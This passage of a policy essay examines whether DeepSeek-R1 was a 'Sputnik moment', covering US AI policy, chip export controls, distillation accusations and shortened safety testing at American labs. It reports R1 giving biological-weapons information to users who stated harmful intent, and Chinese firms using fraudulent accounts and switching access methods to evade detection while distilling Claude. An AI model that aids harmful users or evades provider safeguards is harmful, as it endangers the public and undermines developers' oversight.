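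The two episodes are more alike in timing than this suggests. Explorer 1 followed Sputnik by just under four months, and R1 followed o1-preview by four. But the United States was the follower in 1958, and R1 came much closer to matching o1 than Explorer 1, at about 14 kg, came to matching the 84 kg Sputnik.

Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, adds that Sputnik owed little to American expertise, whereas DeepSeek depends on American chips. This dependence matters because Washington could withhold the chips, and the argument over R1 soon turned to export controls.

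Atalan's other objection is that the AI race is continuous. Each side draws on the other's research, and no single demonstration decides the race. Michael Horowitz, one of the experts Froman (2025) consulted at the Council on Foreign Relations for *DeepSeek*, similarly argued that if DeepSeek could build on open models and on the outputs of closed ones, being first may not bring a lasting advantage. A lead that a follower can erase in a few months is worth less, so it justifies fewer risks. But a leader who wants to stay ahead must keep regaining that lead, and may never feel able to slow down. Horowitz favoured investing during the time gained through export controls.

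R1 also differed from Sputnik in its openness. DeepSeek published the model's weights and explained its method, whereas American engineers couldn't learn from Sputnik's signal how to build the rocket that launched it. Rampell accepts this and calls R1 a gift because of it, but he still thinks the Sputnik comparison "probably understates" what happened. He argues that a rocket takes a year to replace, while software can reach billions of people at once. He also expects AI to do many kinds of work and to shape what people believe, so it matters who controls it. These are reasons to think AI is more important than satellites, but they would apply equally to o1 or any other strong model, so they don't show that R1 was a turning point.

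DeepSeek-R1 most resembled Sputnik in the surprise it caused. Eisenhower's administration had expected the Soviet launch but was unprepared for the public's concern, according to the archivists' introduction to *John Foster, Dulles to James C. Hagerty, October 8, 1957* (Dulles, 1957). DeepSeek also caught Washington off guard, even though the company had published its research and officials knew that it used American chips.

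Atalan rejected the comparison, but he wrote that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment unless the United States increased its commitment to AI infrastructure, encouraged open models and reformed its export controls. Rampell, who thought the term too weak, also wanted open models and faster progress. Much of the disagreement over the word "Sputnik" made little difference to the policies people wanted.

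### Two witnesses before Congress

The disagreement between Thierer and Tim Fist at a House Science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025 had more at stake. Fist was from the Institute for Progress, a research organisation that promotes innovation. They agreed that America should stay ahead but proposed quite different ways of doing it.

Fist (2025) called the Sputnik analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American models, though that figure, like Amodei's estimate, is for V3, not R1. His stronger complaint was that officials in Washington had no team able to judge a foreign model quickly, so their first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of itself. He wanted the government to hire people who had worked on frontier models and could assess Chinese systems before they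 made headlines. Satellites played a similar role in ending the missile gap.

He also used DeepSeek to argue for safety research, saying that companies put too little into making models reliable and understanding how they work, and that trustworthy American models would win customers abroad. He proposed an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to explain what happens inside AI systems. He doubted that testing American models before release would be enough, because someone would soon publish an open model with the same dangerous abilities. He therefore argued that American companies should warn the government about new hacking abilities and use their own models to find and repair weak software first. That plan depends on having a lead, since a follower eight months behind leaves defenders roughly eight months to make repairs.

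Thierer fully accepted the Sputnik label and said that his "worst fears" had come true. He listed new models from Alibaba and Tencent and an agent called Manus, all of which appeared within two months of R1. He said America "must race ahead". He thought export controls would not contain China, and he wanted Congress to override or suspend almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He believed "fear-based policies" would let China win. Thierer had been promoting a pause on state AI rules since 2024, when he still believed America was comfortably ahead, so his advice did not depend on the size of the gap.

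Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, told the hearing that the committee's members had already understood in the previous Congress that American leadership was under threat. She said R1 made many other Americans aware of the threat.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the new action plan should contain. OpenAI's reply, which Lehane (2025) signed on 13 March, includes the sentence that newspapers quoted most: "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing." He wrote that R1 was at best on a par with several American models and mattered as a gauge of the competition.

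OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share information and let federal experts examine their models. In return, the government would protect them from liability and from state rules on the safety of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that such laws would help China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This argument has some merit, but the bills were only proposals, so they could not explain why America's lead had shrunk. California's governor had vetoed the one measure Lehane named, SB 1047, in 2024.

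Lehane's other large request concerned copyright. He wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for training on their work. Lehane also proposed that friendly countries keep risky Chinese models and Chinese-made equipment out of their data centres.

Lehane states in the submission that all these proposals came from the Economic Blueprint, OpenAI's policy paper of 13 January, except the copyright proposal, which updated the Blueprint. OpenAI (2025) published a one-page summary on the same day that covers every main request and does not mention DeepSeek. R1 gave OpenAI a new argument for a list it had written a week before the model's release.

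Anthropic drew a different lesson. It reported that R1 would give information about biological weapons even to users who said they meant harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate danger, but argued that the government needed to watch AI systems more closely. According to Just Security's comparison of the submissions, Anthropic wanted to keep the government's AI Safety Institute and give it a firm legal basis, so that it could test models for threats to national security. Anthropic also wanted tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Building quickly and testing more are compatible, and a country that did both would be racing without cutting safety.

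Google did not mention DeepSeek, but it also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models and for broad rights to train on copyrighted material. It opposed disclosure rules that might reveal trade secrets and warned that new export rules could burden American cloud providers such as itself.

Google's submission sought relief from state laws without pointing to DeepSeek, while Anthropic pointed to DeepSeek and asked for more government testing. Each company's requests fit its business and earlier positions much better than they fit anything R1 had revealed. Still, OpenAI evidently expected the DeepSeek argument to persuade officials.

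### Which policies owe anything to R1?

If R1 led to a policy, that policy should have started after the alarm of late January 2025 and should be hard to explain without that alarm. A mention of DeepSeek would also be evidence of a link, though politicians can cite an event that did not influence them or respond to one without naming it.

| Step | Under way before 27 January 2025? | Names DeepSeek? | Other sufficient cause |
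|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, 21 January 2025 | yes | no | OpenAI's need for computing power |
| Executive Order 14179, 23 January | yes | no | Republican promise of 2024 |
| Vance's Paris speech, 11 February | no | no | existing hostility to AI regulation |
| Ban on enforcing state AI laws, May to July | idea dates from 2024 | no | lobbying against state bills |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July | ordered on 23 January | not in its passages on deregulation, state laws or open models | the order's deadline |
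| Genesis Mission, 24 November | similar plan in 2024 | no | Energy Department's own plans |
| Order against state AI laws, 11 December | no | no | Congress's refusal to act |

Commentators have sometimes reversed the order of events. The Diplomat offers Stargate as evidence that talk of Chinese competition was winning support for AI investment. That may be true of such talk in general, but the money was private, and construction at the first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024. Thierer treated Executive Order 14179 and politicians' statements about R1 as signs of the same new awareness, though Trump had signed the order before most of the politicians spoke.

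The Biden administration had also been speeding up construction. On 14 January 2025, Biden signed an order to lease federal land for AI data centres. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its main recommendation (The Washington Times, 2025). The commission's members wanted a race while most Americans still believed their country was well ahead.

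Vice-President JD Vance gave the first major speech on AI policy after the market fell, at an international summit in Paris. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. He warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states and may have had DeepSeek in mind, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. His main complaint was about European regulation. Trump had repealed Biden's safety order three weeks before the speech, so Vance would probably have given a similar one without R1.

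The timing of the AI Action Plan is good evidence that R1 did not speed up federal policy. The executive order of 23 January gave officials 180 days, until 22 July. The plan appeared on 23 July, so any new urgency R1 created in the White House did not make them finish early.

R1 may have influenced the White House's AI plan. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) calls for leading American open models "founded on American values" because such models could become the world's standard. Several of the organisations that advised the White House had made the same argument. Before R1, American companies had little reason to fear that the world's developers would adopt a Chinese model. Fist told Congress that by April 2025 users had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 12 million times, compared with 24 million for Meta's. The plan's support for open models is probably R1's clearest effect on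 domestic policy, although the Biden administration had already decided against restricting them. The plan also instructs CAISI, the government's testing centre, to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

The plan includes measures for both speed and safety. It tells agencies to find and remove regulations that hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. It also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for more testing of models. Fist had asked for much the same in April. *Winning the Race*, as the plan is titled, justifies both kinds of measure by the need to lead.

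Congress had the best chance to turn alarm about China into deregulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Supporters argued, like OpenAI and Thierer, that a patchwork of state laws would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, after members of both parties objected that it would stop states from protecting children and consumers. Senators knew about DeepSeek by then, but the fear of falling behind was not enough to save the provision.

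The administration then tried weaker tools. In the Action Plan, it asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, but promised to respect "prudent laws". California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing a race with unnamed adversaries. But a presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and Lehane had admitted in a March 2025 footnote that an override would need an act of Congress. The White House set out what it wanted in such an act in March 2026. Congress had not passed one by early October, when American AI companies were openly debating whether to slow down.

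The response to R1 looks least like the response to Sputnik in public spending on science. In 1958, after Sputnik, Congress paid to train more scientists and engineers. In the spring after R1, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though it tried to protect AI research. Congress refused most of the cut. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the government's laboratories, data and supercomputers for AI research. His order compares its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the Energy Department had proposed a similar programme in July 2024, before R1's release.

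## Why did R1 lead to calls for tighter controls on China, and did they follow?

A leader can also respond to a close follower by trying to slow it down. On 29 January 2025, two days after the market fell, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek worried him. He suggested stronger export controls and tariffs, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. The same day, Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding China up. Lutnick and Brookings were both responding to the fact that DeepSeek had built R1 while the controls were in force.

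### The chips DeepSeek had

The controls began in October 2022. The first version restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model together. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, and sold it to China legally. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted the H800 too. It did so by replacing the connection test with one based on a chip's computing power relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

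Biden's officials were still adding export controls in the weeks before R1, and on paper American controls had never been tighter than when DeepSeek released it. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a package to hinder China's own chip-making (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). In Biden's last week, the bureau issued the "diffusion rule", which introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with exceptions, and also covered the weights of closed AI models. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

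DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50,000 Hopper chips DeepSeek reportedly owned were a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. Amodei, who relays the estimate, thinks the H800s probably reached China before October 2023. The H20, which is weaker at training but good at running finished models, was still legal to export to China. The H100s are disputed. Washington had banned their export to China from the start, so DeepSeek could have obtained them only through smuggling. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

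If DeepSeek's account is right, R1 exposed a loophole that Washington had closed 15 months earlier, so it is weak evidence of how well a ban works once it covers the right chips.

### Amodei's argument

Most of Amodei's January essay defends the controls. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei expects companies to still spend the $10 million and train a better model, which in his example would solve about 46%.

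His example implies a simple formula for the leader's advantage, where C is spending on compute and E is efficiency:

lead in percentage points = 20 × log₁₀ [(E of leader × C of leader) / (E of follower × C of follower)]

Amodei expected both American and Chinese companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods. Both would then gain the same efficiency, so a company with ten times the compute would stay 20 points ahead however cheap training became, although real scores flatten as they approach 100%. He therefore thought a cheap Chinese model made chips no less important.

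He then predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. He expected American companies to have them, but he thought Chinese chips could not compete any time soon, so China would have to import its supply. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, so well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

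If the controls failed, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having such systems. Amodei feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its industrial base, might pull ahead. If the controls worked, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

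He wrote in a footnote that the controls were meant to stop authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance" while letting them share the benefits for medicine and science. He did not argue that a longer lead would give American companies time for safety work. He also wrote that controls were no substitute for competing, since American companies still needed better models. His reasoning favours speed as well as controls, because a leader who believes that a small lead could become permanent has a strong reason to hurry.

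The critic in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* would reluctantly choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but denied that these were the only choices. Amodei's argument also leaves out theft, although a unipolar world lasts only if nobody steals the leading models. A thief would still need many chips to run a stolen model widely, so chip controls would reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

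### Had the controls failed?

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought R1 showed that controls cannot stop other countries from building frontier models. He told AFP that a chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to train more efficiently, according to the Bangkok Post's *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*. Brookings added that American engineers had plenty of computing power and so had less reason to use it efficiently. If China later learned to make leading chips, it would have both good hardware and better methods.

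In the formula, Ding and Brookings think the controls reduce the follower's C but raise its E. That is possible, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could soon use any gain in E too. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told AFP that V3's training cost fit the historical trend, which leaves little extra efficiency to explain. Amodei thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity could not be the main reason for its inventions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did call the embargo a major hurdle.

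Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, replied to such criticism that controls take time to work. A company keeps the chips it has already bought and falls behind as its rivals move to newer ones. When DeepSeek trained V3, the ban on H800s was little more than a year old. An article in The Wire China pointed out that reasoning models also improve when they use more computing power to answer. A shortage of chips would therefore limit how a company trained its models and how well and how widely it could run them.

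One way to test Ding's view is to check whether Chinese companies have become more efficient than the general trend would predict. V3 doesn't settle this, because it beat the trend under only one of Amodei's two estimates.

The gap over time is a better test. If controls work with a delay, the gap should have widened in 2025 and 2026, as American companies installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023 and CAISI's estimate of eight months in 2026 show no clear widening. That supports Ding's explanation, but only if Chinese companies lacked the newer chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell hardware. If the study is right, the gap stayed small partly because Chinese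 companies got the chips despite the controls. That would be a reason for Washington to enforce the controls better, whereas Ding's explanation is a reason to give them up.

Chinese companies have behaved as if chips were scarce. Moonshot, for example, limited new subscriptions to K3. When Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China". He had an interest in discouraging such rules, but he would have had little to complain about if Tencent could easily do without American chips. The controls probably do make progress more expensive for Chinese companies, but they have not yet widened the measured gap.

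### Bans on DeepSeek itself

The quickest official reaction was to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The US Navy warned sailors not to use it before the market fell. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025, New York and Virginia followed in February, and parts of the Commerce Department did the same in March. Officials were mainly worried about security and data going to China, as they had been with TikTok. The bans protected government data but did not slow DeepSeek's research.

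Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January 2025 to end trade in AI technology with China. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. Congress enacted neither bill that year, but its December defence act required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest official case against DeepSeek in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025. The committee alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, shaped its answers to suit the party, had very probably copied American models, and used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. It called for wider chip controls and better enforcement, and Washington had just taken one such step.

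### How the chip controls changed

| Date | Step | Effect on China | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell H20s | tighter | possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it won't enforce the diffusion rule | looser, through other countries | burden on American companies |
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | looser | trade talks; keeping China on American technology |
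| September 2025 | "Affiliates Rule" extends blacklists to subsidiaries | tighter | closing a loophole |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | looser | trade talks |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200s | looser | strengthening American technology companies |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that the ban covers Chinese subsidiaries abroad | tighter | ending uncertainty |
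| November 2026 | New rule limits renting chips to Chinese companies | tighter | closing a loophole |

R1 is more likely to have influenced the H20 restriction than any other step. The restriction came within three months of R1's release, Amodei had asked for it, and the H20 is well suited to running reasoning models. But the government's stated reason concerned supercomputers, and the restriction lasted only three months. Lutnick had wanted stronger controls in January, but when the restriction ended, he was commerce secretary and argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

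Washington dropped the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply with it. There was no replacement for 18 months, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). During that time Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them legally in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Affiliates Rule, which covered companies at least half-owned by firms on American blacklists, lasted about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it after trade negotiations, according to Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

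Washington went further in the other direction over the H200, which is more powerful than any chip DeepSeek reportedly owned when it released R1. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse an application. Now they would judge each one on its merits, provided that the seller met several conditions:

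- The chip must stay below set limits on computing power and memory speed, which exclude Blackwell chips.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- Sales may not delay any American order.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen the customers who will use them remotely.

*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the testing condition brings the chips into the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had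 also concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. The administration could therefore present both a ban and a sale as protecting America's lead.

Beijing then held up the sales. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had reportedly pulled back after guidance from their government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and suspected hidden vulnerabilities in hardware that had passed through the United States. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, 12 times DeepSeek's reported stock of Hopper chips in January 2025. Either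 Beijing considered chips less decisive than Amodei did, or it accepted a shortage to avoid depending on the United States later.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

The day before, the Commerce Department had released its rule on remote access, due to take effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That amount equals about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), so even a cluster half the size of the one that trained V3 would need a licence. The rule covers chips already installed abroad and requires licences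 for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule. The department now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, though it earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules.

The department said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed about it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most outspoken advocate of sales to China, had left the company the week before, amid a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage. Days after the rule appeared, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and called him a friend. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump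 As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thought Trump was Beijing's best hope of stopping further controls.

Policy changed direction several times between April 2025 and November 2026, while the estimated gap changed little, so fear of a close follower cannot by itself explain the policy changes. Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying fit the timing of the looser rules much better.

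### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid, and Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of this. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Guo and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages in the training data contained them. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers but not the long chains of steps that R1 learned to write.

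The accusations of 2026 were more specific. In February Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That is a small share but not a trivial amount, since DeepSeek had trained the final R1 on about 800,000 worked examples before its last round of reinforcement learning. Anthropic also wrote to lawmakers about the practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*.

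In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Anthropic had published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, five weeks before K3 appeared, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training.

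Taboga regards how well distillation works, and how much it costs, as unresolved. If it works well, it weakens Amodei's case, because a follower can become more efficient without more chips. Amodei took no position in his essay on the reports of distillation. A company that releases a model sooner also lets followers start distilling it sooner, so it may widen its lead more by restricting access than by racing to release.

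### The dispute over Kimi K3

After K3, the debate over restricting sales to China widened to include whether Americans should be allowed to download Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Reports followed that the administration was considering curbs on Chinese open-weight models.

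On 22 July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, sent the administration a letter from 179 start-ups and founders opposing a ban on Chinese models. The group argued that American leadership required good American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones, and that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* quotes one member, Suhail Doshi, who predicted that a ban would make "hundreds of companies" shut down at once. He was probably exaggerating, since those companies could have switched to American models at a higher price, but his prediction shows how widely American start-ups had come to rely on Chinese models.

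Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others also defended open models in a second letter. They warned policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation", and described distillation as widely used. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025 and asked Washington that March to keep risky Chinese models out of friendly countries' data centres. Anthropic signed neither letter, according to Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*. Commercial interests explain much of these positions. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the second letter, sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google rent out computers that run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with K3.

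Sacks, who had left his White House post but still had influence with Trump, wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that America would win if it avoided unnecessary rules. He had drawn the same lesson from R1. A White House spokeswoman said the administration was "accelerating innovation to further widen the gap". Anonymous sources told Politico that officials had not seriously considered an outright ban.

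R1's MIT licence allows anyone to sell access to the model without dealing with DeepSeek. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires cloud companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot before they resell the model as a service. Graham and Xu argue in *Kimi's Tightrope* that this makes K3 easier to regulate, because Washington could forbid the agreements without trying to stop downloads. The November rule instead targeted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

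## Did American AI companies cut safety work to stay ahead?

Washington could try to slow the follower, but American AI companies had to speed up or accept a smaller lead. A company that wanted to move faster after R1 could release models earlier, test them for less time, publish less about their risks, or loosen its safety framework. It could also publish an open-weight model to win back developers who had started using DeepSeek's.

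The evidence differs for each way a company might race. An early release counts as racing only if the company had planned a later one. Companies seldom say how long they test, so most evidence of shorter testing comes from testers who talk to journalists. Anyone can see that a safety report is missing or a rule has changed, but it is harder to establish why.

### Did R1 bring releases forward?

On Monday 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 in a post and promised "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*. BGR also quoted the post's last line, "We will pull up some releases." Taken literally, the post announced that OpenAI would race because of DeepSeek.

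OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days after the market fell, but it had not moved the date. It had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, published by BGR, pointed out that on 17 January, three days before R1, Altman had thanked the outside researchers who tested o3-mini and said it would launch in about two weeks. Before the market fell, he had also announced that free users would get the model and how many questions paying users could ask. BGR dates the last of these posts to the Sunday. But he promised free access on 23 January, when R1 had been free for three days, so DeepSeek may have influenced that decision.

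The other launches give mixed evidence.

| OpenAI release | What the public knew before 27 January 2025 | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 31 January | due by the end of January | none in the date |
| Deep research, 2 February | no date | possible |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February | press reports of a model in development | no clear sign |
| o3, 16 April | announced in December | unlikely, since OpenAI first put it off |
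| gpt-oss (open-weight), 5 August | no plan | probable |

Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is the launch Altman most likely had in mind. OpenAI released it to its highest-paying subscribers six days after his post and published the tool's safety report more than three weeks after the release. But Google had been selling a similar tool, also called Deep Research, since December, so competition from another American company also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

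TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* reports that in mid-February Altman cancelled the separate release of o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, and said the company would build it into GPT-5. He wanted to simplify a confusing range of products. He reversed the decision in April, but if OpenAI had been rushing to answer R1, it would hardly have started by cancelling the release of its strongest reasoning model.

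R1's clearest effect on an OpenAI product was small. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would show users more of its models' reasoning, which it had hidden in o1, and he credited R1 for this. OpenAI made the change within a week.

Meta's managers were alarmed too, and reportedly set up several "war rooms" to study how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. Yet according to The Information, Meta delayed its next model, Llama 4, at least twice because it was weak at reasoning and mathematics, and released it only in April. A strong rival can delay a release because a company gains little from launching a model that performs worse than a free one.

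Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff in a February memo that competition had sped up enormously and that the final race to human-level AI had begun. He recommended a 60-hour week and complained that Google's products had too many filters. The memo is better evidence of pressure on safeguards than any launch date, but the published extracts concern competition in general, and Google had been losing attention to OpenAI since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

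American companies also kept releasing models after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, which seems too late to be a response to Kimi K3. By the end of that month, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed training its next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

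### From six months of testing to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. Its eight sources, who were OpenAI staff and outside testers, said that testers now had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some of those testing o3 had less than a week. The sources also said the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

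OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days later, OpenAI explained its reasoning in the new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said that reasoning methods let it improve models more often and with less new training, so it needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model would go through automated tests, and experts would examine some models in more depth.

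This defence has some merit. OpenAI had already tested o1, so testers did not have to start from scratch with o3, and the six months spent testing GPT-4 were unusually long. But automated tests are best at detecting dangers that someone has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested o3 before its release and wrote that it had relatively little time to do so.

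Accounts of the story differed on which rival was to blame. The Financial Times named Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two other articles drew on its reporting. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) named no rival, while *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (TechBriefly, 2025) blamed competition from open-weight models, particularly DeepSeek's. TechBriefly's short summary offers no evidence of its own, so it is a poor basis for blaming DeepSeek.

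The timing also suggests that China was not the cause. By May 2024, eight months before R1, competition from Google had already led OpenAI to shorten its safety testing from months to about a week. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o because executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

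OpenAI also would no longer check before release whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for example to swing an election, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said its framework was for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It would deal with persuasion by setting rules on how customers use its products and by investigating misuse.

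Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another change. OpenAI had previously promised to test versions of its models that it had retrained to bring out dangerous abilities. The new framework mentions such retraining mainly for models whose weights OpenAI will publish. Testing fewer retrained models may save time, but it can also miss what a thief could do with a stolen model. OpenAI gave a technical reason for faster testing and cited its definition of severe harm to explain why it dropped persuasion. It cited no Chinese competitor for either change.

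### Missing and late safety reports

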